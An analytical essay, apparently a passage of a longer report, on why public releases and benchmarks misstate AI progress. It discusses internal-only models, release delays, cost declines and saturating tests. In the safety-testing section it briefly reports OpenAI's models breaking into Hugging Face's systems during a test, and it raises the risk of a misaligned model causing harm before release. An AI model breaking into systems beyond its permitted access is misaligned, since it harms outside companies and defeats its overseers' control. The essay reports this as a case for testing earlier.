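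Denain and Wu point out that a competitor that learns what worked at the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost, without repeating the search. The leader's research spending then looks very large relative to its lead.

### Large training runs that disappointed

Small tests miss some problems, which a company may discover only after paying for a full-sized run. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is the best-known case. In April 2025, Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models and previewed Behemoth, which it was still training. The model had nearly two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. Meta published scores that put it ahead of GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics benchmarks, but nobody outside Meta could run the tests.

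Meta never released Behemoth. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because of poor internal results, and that the leaders of Meta's new AI lab had discussed abandoning it.

Outsiders therefore saw impressive scores, then a delay, then leaks. Without the leaks, they couldn't have told a disappointing model from an excellent one that Meta was keeping for its own staff. The money wasn't entirely wasted, because Llama 4 Maverick, one of the smaller models Meta did release, had learned partly from Behemoth's output.

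OpenAI had similar trouble with a model code-named Orion. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the company had done at least two large training runs for it, and that each fell short of researchers' hopes. An earlier trial of a new design, called Arrakis, had run so slowly that OpenAI learned not to attempt the same thing at a larger scale, which probably saved far more resources than the trial used.

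OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for developers less than five months later in favour of a cheaper model. Epoch AI counts GPT-4.5's final run as product spending because the model reached the public. Only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went into products, and most of that tenth was for a model that developers could use only briefly.

### Infrastructure that pays off later

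Researchers with time to spare may also improve the systems they use to build models, such as the software that divides a training run among thousands of chips. If engineers raise chip utilisation from 25% to 30%, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $187 million instead of $225 million. This work might take six months and improve no current product, but every later run of that size would cost about $37 million less.

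Monitoring software finds faults before they waste much computing. Meta's 2024 technical report on Llama 3 describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, during which the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Because software detected and handled most of the faults, the chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A company without such tools would have had to pay for more chip time or wait longer for the model.

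Data pipelines collect text, remove duplicates and filter out poor material. Engineers can reuse them for the next model, along with test environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks such as fixing software and a program marks the result. An environment built this month may contribute nothing until the next round of reinforcement learning.

### The productivity J-curve

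Economists have studied a similar delay across whole economies. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that a major new technology requires a lot of investment that official statistics miss, such as retraining staff and reorganising work. At first, this takes workers' time away from producing goods that statisticians count, so productivity looks worse than it is. Later, the investment raises output, and productivity growth looks better than it is because the statistics never recorded the investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like a J. The three economists calculated that including the hidden investment in computers and software would raise the measured level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

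The same thing could happen at an AI company. Suppose its researchers do 100 units of work a year, 10 on tools and 90 on models. AI raises the total to 150, and the company puts 70 into tools and 80 into models. Outsiders see work on models fall by 11%, although researchers are doing 50% more work overall. The next year, the researchers again do 150 units of work but spend only 10 on tools. The new tools make the other 140 units 25% more effective, so they achieve as much as 175 units would have without the tools. Progress on models more than doubles from the previous year, although the researchers are working no faster.

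The dip occurs only because the share of work going into tools rose. If the company had put 40% of its work into tools in both years, work on models would have risen from 60 units to 90, and outsiders would have seen the full 50% increase straight away. If an AI company has always put a large share of its work into infrastructure, that share can't explain why a recent gain is missing.

The comparison with a national economy has limits. A country's figures average over many thousands of firms, so investment can pay off overall even when some of it fails. A single AI company might build a training system for a design it later drops, and its measured productivity would then dip and never recover. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson could use stock prices to estimate the value of firms' hidden investments, but no market prices one lab's data pipeline. AI companies also change their chips and methods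 so often that a tool may be obsolete before it has saved as much work as it took to build.

### Delayed effort and lost effort

Effort is delayed if a later model benefits from it and lost if none does. Delayed effort includes a data pipeline that the next model uses, a successful experiment waiting for the next training run, and a failure that keeps the company from an expensive mistake. Lost effort includes a tool that nobody uses, a crashed run that reveals nothing, and a second team's repeat of an experiment whose result the first team never wrote down.

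A company can invest in useful infrastructure and still end up behind where it would have been without it. Suppose its best model normally gains 10 points a year on a capabilities index. The company puts 30% of its effort into infrastructure for a year, and the model gains only 7 points. If the infrastructure then makes the whole team 20% more productive, the model gains 12 points a year and makes up the missing 3 points in 18 months. If the infrastructure is obsolete after 12 months, the model makes up only 2 of the 3 points.

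As with a release delay, anyone who attributes slow progress to investment should be able to say when the benefit will arrive. If models still improve at the old rate after that date, the effort was probably lost, or productivity rose less than the company thought. Spending records can't show which, because a company that spends more each year for the same progress may be wasting the increase, or may need all of it as ideas get harder to find.

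## Models used inside companies before or without release

Some of the research effort that never appears in a product goes into models that already work but that customers cannot use. GPT-4 is an early and well-documented case. According to its system card, it finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI used the time to test the model and train it to behave better. Some of the public had already been using GPT-4 without knowing it, through Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which had been open to some users since February. Microsoft confirmed this on the day of the release.

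In July 2025, OpenAI researchers announced on social media that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It was a different model from GPT-5, which OpenAI launched a few weeks later. AI Frontiers reported that the experimental model was still months from release.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in stages. The first report of staff using it, AI Productivity's *Anthropic Employees Have Been Testing an Internal System Called Mythos Since February*, dates this to 24 February 2026, but the evidence is weak because it comes from observations circulating among Claude users that Anthropic had not confirmed. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that a data leak had exposed the model and a draft announcement describing it as expensive to run and not ready for general release. Anthropic published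 the model's *System Card* (2026) on 7 April and gave access to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. On 28 May, it announced that it had made enough progress on safeguards to offer Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed two more models in its August *Risk Report* (2026), calling them only Model 1 and Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises what the company wrote about them. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely, even internally. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI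 risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The most recent case is a model that OpenAI began training on 28 August 2026. By 21 September it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by the model. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the model responsibly.

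| Model | First known internal use or result | Public release | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished August 2022; start of staff use unknown | 14 March 2023 | OpenAI's system card and announcement |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Result announced July 2025; start of staff use unknown | Unknown | OpenAI researchers' posts; AI Frontiers |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, unconfirmed | Selected organisations, 7 April 2026; no known general release of this version | AI Productivity; Anthropic |
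| Anthropic's Model 1 | Unknown; probably before 15 July 2026, the last date the risk report covers | None expected | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Unknown; probably before 15 July 2026 | None planned as of August 2026 | Mowshowitz; Axios |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Training began 28 August 2026; results by 21 September | Not released by 6 October 2026; later date unknown | OpenAI; OpenAI |

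A release delay starts when a model enters general use inside the company, and only the Mythos Preview date may mark that point. The date GPT-4 finished training is a rough substitute, because staff might have started using the model earlier or later. For the two mathematics models, outsiders know when results appeared, but a few researchers can produce a result long before the rest of the company has access.

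Even with a reliable date for first internal use, the length of the delay depends on what counts as a release. Mythos Preview reached selected companies six weeks after staff got it, if staff did get it on 24 February. By 28 May, more than three months after that date, the general public still had no model of the same standard.

### Reasons to hold a model back

The leaked draft about Mythos mentioned the cost of running it. A larger language model generally does more calculation for every word it writes. If a new model needs five times as much calculation as the old one, the company has to charge far more or accept a lower profit, and many customers won't pay five times the price for answers that are only sometimes better. The company may prefer to wait until it can train a smaller model to do nearly as well.

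A company may also lack the chips to serve a larger model to customers at any price, yet have enough for its own researchers to use it every day. Suppose the company needs 100,000 chips to handle all requests with its current model, and the new model needs five times as much computation per request. If a fifth of requests move to the new model, the company needs 180,000 chips. If only its staff switch, and they make 1% of requests, it needs 104,000.

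Other models are unfinished. Companies save versions of a model during training, and staff can tolerate a version that sometimes ignores instructions, especially if they know the people who can fix it. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts less than six weeks after it began training the model that wrote them. Some models were never meant for release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions of this kind, and that Model 2 was one of them.

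Safety testing accounts for part of most delays, including GPT-4's. Anthropic now also reviews models before deploying them internally, as its risk report describes. An earlier review can postpone staff use and public release equally, which leaves the delay between them unchanged. Some evaluators want more of the testing to happen during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that external deployment is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. The Axios article that quotes him, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, covers a recent example in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

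If the tests find a dangerous ability, the company may need months to build safeguards. In the draft that Fortune saw, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to understand the new model's cybersecurity risks and share its findings with defenders. It then spent at least seven weeks, from 7 April to 28 May, preparing safeguards for a wide release. In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. GPT-6 Astra was out by the time Epoch AI published its October study of AI agents, so the delay was short.

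A company may also worry about helping its rivals. A competitor can buy access to a model and train another model on its answers, which is known as distillation, or use the model to speed up its own research. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment because of a similar concern, though those redactions protected information rather than a model. Mowshowitz suggests that the same worry could explain why Model 2 stayed internal, or that the model might be too specialised or too dangerous to sell. All three explanations are guesses, and they differ from the one Anthropic gave Axios.

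In 2026 the US government began to affect release dates too. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

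A 30-day review may add little delay, because it is shorter than any complete delay in the table and officials can test a model while the company finishes its own tests. During the June withdrawal, the public had to use older Anthropic models for 19 days, although nothing suggests that the company's research had gone backwards. An index that dates each model by its first release would not show this gap.

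### Why companies release anyway

An unreleased model brings in no money from customers, but the company still has to pay for the chips that trained it and those that will train the next one. Once a competitor sells something as good, holding the model back loses the company customers and no longer keeps the ability out of anyone's hands.

Companies seem to feel this pressure. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. This suggests that companies are less willing to let a release date slip, but it doesn't prove that they have shortened their own tests, because the testers also face other problems, such as rising computing costs and limits on how many requests they can send.

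However, competition only forces a company to sell a model that is good enough, which need not be its best. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April and acknowledged that it fell short of Mythos Preview, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). It launched Opus 4.8 on 28 May, while Mythos was still restricted. Outsiders who judged Anthropic by the models it sold to everyone would have underrated it throughout this period.

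### Are internal models only months ahead?

Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney gave the best-known argument that the gap between internal and public models could widen in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025). They approve of the months each major model spends inside the company for testing and refinement. But they argue that once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, the company gains an advantage by being the only one to use it, and selling it would give competitors the same tool. The model then helps build a stronger successor, which is even more valuable to keep. In their view, the company may never release some of its most important systems.

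The opposing view is that internal models are only months ahead of released ones and will stay that way, because companies need the revenue and cannot count on keeping a lead. Both sides agree on the size of the gap in 2025, but they disagree about whether a company will still want to sell its best model when that model is also better at research than anyone on its staff.

Model 2 is the clearest case for Acharya and Delaney. Anthropic's staff use it heavily, partly for work that goes into building other models, and the public may never get it. How far ahead it is depends on the measure. Mowshowitz estimates that it leads by only about a month of progress on Anthropic's general index, though he suspects that estimate is too low. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scores 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview scores 54.8%, which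 is 4.5 points above Mythos 5, so a difference of a few points may mean little, but Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is nearly three times as large. A company could have an internal model that is only slightly better in general but much more useful for research.

But Model 2 may not have stayed ahead of released models for long. On 1 September, about seven weeks after the last date the risk report covers, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and described it as the public form of its most capable model. If that description includes internal models, customers had a model at least as good as Model 2 by then. Model 2's lead could still have lasted much longer than seven weeks, because nobody outside Anthropic knows when staff first used it.

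GPT-4 and Mythos Preview suggest that companies have new models months before the public does. GPT-4 reached the public about seven months after training, and Anthropic was preparing a wide release of Mythos-level models about three months after its staff reportedly got the first one. Two cases from different companies are not enough to show that delays are getting shorter. Even if they are, faster research can produce a bigger lead in three months than seven months did in 2022.

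OpenAI's mathematics model could support either side. OpenAI says it is working to release the model, and if it does so within a few months, the case will look much like GPT-4's. In the meantime, some mathematicians worry about being left behind. An independent advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study warned that research on private models could create "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

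Kirgis and colleagues noted that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. A company that sells a model limited in this way can earn money from nearly all its customers without giving competitors full use of its best research tool. Acharya and Delaney were right about the incentive, but a company can act on it without keeping the whole model secret.

On balance, the known cases suggest leads of months, and Model 2 is an early sign that some useful models may never be released. But the sample is biased, because a model can enter the table only if the company mentions it, a journalist hears of it or its work appears in public. A model that a company had used secretly for two years would be the best evidence for a large gap, but outsiders wouldn't know about it.

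### How an unreleased model comes to light

Mathematical proofs are unusually good evidence about a private model because mathematicians can check them without access to the model. The 722 manuscripts cover 372 families of results, and many come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Constantin reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI already sells, so the cost of running the model doesn't look like the main obstacle to releasing it.

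Readers of the proofs can therefore be confident that by October 2026 OpenAI had a model that could do original mathematics with little help. But they can't tell from the proofs how well it plans experiments or fixes broken training runs, abilities that matter more for the pace of AI research.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 families of results corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. Without the number of problems tried, readers could not have distinguished this model from one that had made progress on 90% of 413 problems. The 9% also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. It would have been lower for a harder list and might have been much higher for a list of minor questions.

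Most announcements don't include a count of failures. If a company reports that an internal model found a serious flaw in a widely used program, the program's owners can confirm the flaw. But the model may have searched a thousand other programs and found nothing, or sent its users hundreds of false alarms. The olympiad announcement left less room for selective reporting, since the contest has only six problems and OpenAI acknowledged that the model had failed to solve one. Readers still couldn't know whether OpenAI would have mentioned the model if it had solved only two.

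These glimpses of unreleased models show what a model can do at its best, but little about how often it performs that well. Research staff need a model to be reliable on ordinary work. A model that proves a famous theorem but gets every third experiment wrong could speed up a company less than a weaker model that seldom makes mistakes.

Evidence from leaks and accidents is less flattering to companies than what they choose to disclose. Anthropic did not choose to reveal Mythos in March, and OpenAI did not intend its models to break into another company's systems. Reporters also learned of Meta's and OpenAI's disappointing training runs through leaks. But people tend to leak dramatic news, so leaks are less likely to reveal a slightly better model that helps staff write code every day. Customers' guesses are even weaker evidence. Some Claude users noticed that the service had become more reliable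 in February 2026 and, according to AI Productivity, wondered whether Mythos was the cause. Anthropic had not confirmed this, and a website can become more reliable for many other reasons.

On 29 September the advisory group asked AI companies to stop testing private models on hard mathematical problems, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Publishing these details would show outsiders how much help a model had needed, but ending the tests would leave them with fewer results to learn from. If OpenAI had followed the first request from the start, mathematicians would have had no sudden pile of manuscripts to check, and the rest of the world would have had no proof of what the company's model could do.

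### When the public gets a weaker version

An exact release date can still be misleading, because the public may get a different version from the one staff use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same trained model. Fable 5.1, the public version, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

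The difference can be large in the restricted fields. When the earlier Fable 5 detected a cybersecurity task, it passed the task to Claude Opus 4.8, so it performed about as well as that older model. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which its staff use heavily, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on the same kind of task. An outsider who tested Fable 5 on such tasks would have concluded that Anthropic had made almost no progress.

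A company can also release a version of a model that spends less time on each answer. On 21 July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini Deep Think model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Eleven days later, Google began selling Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which it called a variation of that model. The original took hours to work on a hard problem. The product was faster but reached only the bronze standard in Google's own tests. Google gave the full version to a small group of mathematicians, but subscribers still did not have it, so the eleven-day gap understates the delay in releasing the gold-medal ability.

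## What public benchmark series register and miss

Once a model is on sale, testers can score it and compare it with every model before it. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as it had before, so a large enough change in the pace of AI progress does show in public scores. But those scores can't show what caused the change, and some kinds of progress barely affect them.

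### How one scale joins different tests

The index compares models that took different tests through other models that took both. Suppose model A takes only an easy benchmark and scores 50%, while model B scores 88% on it. By the logistic formula given earlier, with a slope of 1, B is 2 units more capable than A. B also takes a hard benchmark and scores 27%, so the hard benchmark is 1 unit above B. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which puts C 1 unit above the benchmark, 2 above B and 4 above A.

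The result depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, B would be half a unit below it and C half a unit above, so C would lead B by 1 unit instead of 2. In practice, a computer estimates the slopes, abilities and difficulties together from little data. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and the typical model has scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

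Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Zero has no special meaning, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80.

### The acceleration of 2024

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. For each of 5,000 possible dates, it fitted two straight lines to the trend that met at that date. The lines that met on 8 April 2024 had the smallest squared errors. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, an increase that Epoch AI describes as about 90%.

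A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI also used two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better in 90% of the samples on one criterion and about 80% on the other. The size of the speed-up and the date of the bend are much less certain. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

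Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons, which grew 40% faster from October 2024 than before. A speedup of that size would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

Both bends roughly coincide with the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. The interval for the index's bend ends three weeks before that release, but the method may explain this. It requires the lines to meet, so they must start rising early to reach a sudden jump. When Epoch AI later dropped this requirement, it found both a jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models.

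Even if reasoning models caused the acceleration, the scores don't show which part of the change mattered. Epoch AI notes that over the same few months, companies gave models more computation for each answer, used more reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. AI's help with research is an unlikely main cause, since Anthropic's coding agent, for example, did not appear until February 2025. Comparing 2026 with 2023 will therefore show that the pace of progress roughly doubled, even if AI has done nothing to speed up research since.

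### The public trend in 2026

In its newest analysis, with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the scores of record-setting reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning models before them. The estimate of 6 is lower than the earlier 8.3 partly because Epoch AI grouped models by type instead of by date and left out those from before 2023.

The line for reasoning models shows no obvious further acceleration. Claude Fable 5 set the latest record in the data, scoring 162.5 when it was released on 9 June, while the line was at 162.0. Yet METR estimated that the pace of progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled.

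The public trend line isn't precise enough to contradict METR. Epoch AI extended it to 3 December, when it would reach 168.8, and gave a 90% range of 165.2 to 175.0 for a new record on that date. If the public rate of progress had doubled on 9 June, the line would have reached about 175.7 six months later, only just outside that range.

An industry-wide record can also hide what happens at one company. Anthropic's best public score rose by 4.8 points in 12 days, from Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May to Fable 5, which appears to be the Mythos-level model that the company had promised its customers. The industry record rose by only 0.8 points, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 161.7 in April. Claude Mythos Preview, which selected companies had been using since 7 April, isn't in Epoch AI's data.

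Comparing companies over the same part of the scale gives a little more information. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 150.0. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, while Anthropic gained slightly more in the six and a half months from Claude Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. That could mean Anthropic was improving faster, but it was also following a competitor that had already shown such scores were possible. The difference could also be noise, because the scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, or two to three months of progress at the usual rate.

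### Tests that run out

METR calculates time horizons from more than a hundred software tasks. It times skilled people on most of them, then runs each AI agent on every task six times. It fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well if the agent fails at many of the longer tasks. If it succeeds at nearly all of them, the crossing point depends on a handful of tasks or lies beyond the longest one.

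METR reached that point in 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every five months, so the score could fit either a model on the old trend or one far above it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks METR had at that time.

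Other benchmarks have saturated quickly too. An Anthropic essay reposted by 53AI describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the benchmark's ceiling 15 months later.

An index lasts longer than a single test because its makers can keep adding harder benchmarks. But it still needs models that score in the middle on both the old tests and the new ones. Near the top of a test, small differences in score represent large differences in ability. In the logistic formula, a rise from 98% to 99% represents the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 67%. On a test of 100 questions, one lucky guess or one faulty question could produce the rise from 98% to 99%.

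### Work without an answer key

Most benchmarks use tasks that a program can mark, but a lot of valuable work is hard to mark automatically. It is hard, for example, to write a program that decides whether a short story is good. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, gives three reasons why METR's tasks are mostly about software: software skills matter most for the risks METR studies, AI developers concentrate on them, and a program can check the results.

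METR also designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success, so a model doesn't have to find out what a colleague meant or decide which problem deserves attention. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in 2024 on three of its four measures, but this acceleration may not extend to all tasks. Epoch AI points out that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, also involves code, but models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies have not focused on training models for these conditions, and progress on WeirdML did not speed up.

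Research judgement is especially hard to grade. A model could get much better at choosing experiments, and so help a company's staff a great deal, while its benchmark scores stayed the same. Its scores could also rise a lot without any improvement in judgement, as the failed research projects of 2026 suggest. The Anthropic essay says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that people need direct evidence from inside companies. That is a fair point, but it also suits Anthropic, which controls its own internal evidence.

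### Whether every point is the same size

To say that progress has sped up, we need a scale on which each point stands for the same amount of improvement. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but not good evidence of how much better it is.

How large the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 appears depends on the measure. The models were released ten weeks apart, with time horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. That increase in minutes was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, a conclusion Lewis considers absurd. The same increase was 1.3 doublings. On the ECI, the improvement was 5 points, or about four months of progress at the usual rate.

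The size of an ECI point depends on an assumption, even though the points look more natural. The index applies the same logistic curve to every benchmark, after shifting and stretching it, and that curve determines how much ability separates a score of 27% from one of 50%. Other curves can fit the scores about as well. If a point above 127, roughly the record in April 2024, represented only 54% as much improvement as a point below it, 15.5 points above 127 would equal 8.3 points below it, and the acceleration would disappear.

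Lewis suggests that the choice of new benchmarks could have produced something like this. Many benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and the new benchmarks had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. If researchers increasingly tested what reasoning models did best, those models would have risen faster on the index than in general ability. METR's series could have the same flaw. It combines very short tasks with a set of longer ones that may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, and its trend bends near the point where models move from the first set to the second. If so, the two series would share an error, and their agreement would not confirm either one.

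Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. It fits the lack of acceleration on WeirdML, but so does Epoch AI's explanation that companies didn't train for those conditions. It also doesn't affect every comparison. A point between 150 and 162 was the same size for OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever that size was, as long as the mix of tests suited both companies' models equally well.

Whether an acceleration appears can depend on the measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The public index stayed on its straight-line trend for the first few months after February. Pretraining may have sped up without yet having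 much effect on products, or a given drop in loss may now bring less improvement than it used to. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and neither series is a full record of progress.

### Gains that appear as lower prices

A company can use a better method to build a stronger model for the same money or an equally strong model for less. A chart of record scores shows the first kind of gain but misses the second, which has been very large. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

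A chart of record scores can miss large drops in cost, as OpenAI's recent models show. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gives GPT-6 Astra 57 points on its own index, at an average cost of $6.24 per task. In November 2026, it reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Sol matched that score for roughly 94 cents per task, about 15% of the cost. Sol would add nothing to a chart of record scores because it only tied Astra. OpenAI was still holding Astra back in August, so the two models came out at most about three months apart. At Epoch AI's average rate, a cost drop that large would take almost nine months.

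Prices are also an imperfect measure of research progress, because a company can lower them by accepting less profit, moving to cheaper chips or training a small model on a large one's answers. But a model that is cheaper to run also helps the company's own research. If an agent costs 15% as much to run as before, staff can run nearly seven times as many for the same money, even though its benchmark score is no higher.

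A record score can come partly from higher spending. Claude Mythos Preview's high price is one reason its record is hard to interpret.

### What the Mythos Preview jump showed

Anthropic measured the jump on its own version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and few scores link it to Epoch AI's data, so its points aren't directly comparable with public ones. In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of eight of its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above it, which Anthropic considered within the margin of error.

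Anthropic said, without sharing details, that human research rather than help from AI explained the gains it could identify. If that is right, the jump is not evidence that AI was speeding up research. However, the statement covers only the gains Anthropic could identify, and researchers who had the ideas themselves may still have used AI to write the code.

The jump probably wasn't progress that Anthropic had stored up and released all at once. If Anthropic had skipped a release, the next model would still have been on the old trend, not above it. A shorter release delay could account for the 5.8 points only if Anthropic had cut the delay by about five months. Staff had reportedly been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, so the usual delay would have had to be more than six months. Nothing known about Anthropic's earlier models suggests a delay that long.

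A larger model and a new discovery are more plausible explanations. If Mythos Preview was better mainly because it was larger, Anthropic's smaller Opus models should have stayed near the old trend. If it was better because of a method that works at any size, later Opus models should have risen above the trend once Anthropic had time to use the method in them. As a rough test, the table compares Epoch AI's public scores with a line that starts at Opus 4.6's February score of 155.0 and rises by 14 points a year.

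| Model | Release in 2026 | Public ECI | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 157.7 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 159.3 | −1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.8 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 161.5 | +0.1 |

The Opus models stayed close to the line while Fable 5 was above it, which fits the larger-model explanation better. Each score is uncertain by 2 or 3 points, so the test could miss a small gain. But if Anthropic had put the method into Opus 4.8, a gain of nearly 6 points should have been visible by the end of May. Opus 5 then gained 3.9 points in eight weeks, when about 2 would have been normal, so it might contain some of what made Mythos Preview better.

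The test can't rule out a discovery that works mainly in large models, like the "mixture of experts" design in Davidson's example. Such a method would improve Mythos Preview but not Opus, just as a simple increase in size would.

Information about training compute hasn't settled the matter. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that some of the 2026 Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations advanced the frontier, and that many used far less. Mythos Preview may have been large without the enormous training run outsiders imagined, or it may have been an exception.

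One jump in April, whatever its cause, was weak evidence about the pace for the rest of the year. Globaia points out that METR's later finding of a steeper trend at Anthropic depends largely on newer, unreleased models.

### When scores rise faster than ability

Public scores can also exaggerate progress. AI companies know which skills the popular benchmarks test, and they can train models on similar tasks without copying any questions. The scores then improve faster than the models' performance on other work.

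Suppose a company's models improve by 10 points a year at everything. Training aimed at benchmark skills adds another 5 points a year on half of the tests in a public index, so the index rises by about 12.5 points a year. If the company then doubles the effect of that training, the index rises by 15 points a year. Outsiders would see progress speed up by a fifth, although the models were improving no faster at anything except the benchmark skills.

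Rein accepts that testing the skills developers focus on could overstate what AI can do in general. He adds that if the training methods are general, companies may be able to apply them to other work fairly easily once they have a commercial reason to. In that case, benchmark scores would be an early sign of wider progress. If the methods depend on automatic marking, the gap between benchmark scores and performance on other work could last.

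Testers can look for this gap by using tasks that companies had no chance to prepare for, or by asking experts to judge finished work. A single check, like METR's with project maintainers, can show that a benchmark overstates models' abilities, but not that the overstatement grows each year. To find out whether the benchmark distorts the trend, testers would have to repeat the check on older and newer models.

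This error can cancel out a release delay. Suppose one company's internal progress has sped up, but it keeps its best models to itself and sells weaker ones that improve at the old rate. Another company's research has slowed, but it trains its models harder on the skills that benchmarks test. Both could gain 14 points a year on the public index.

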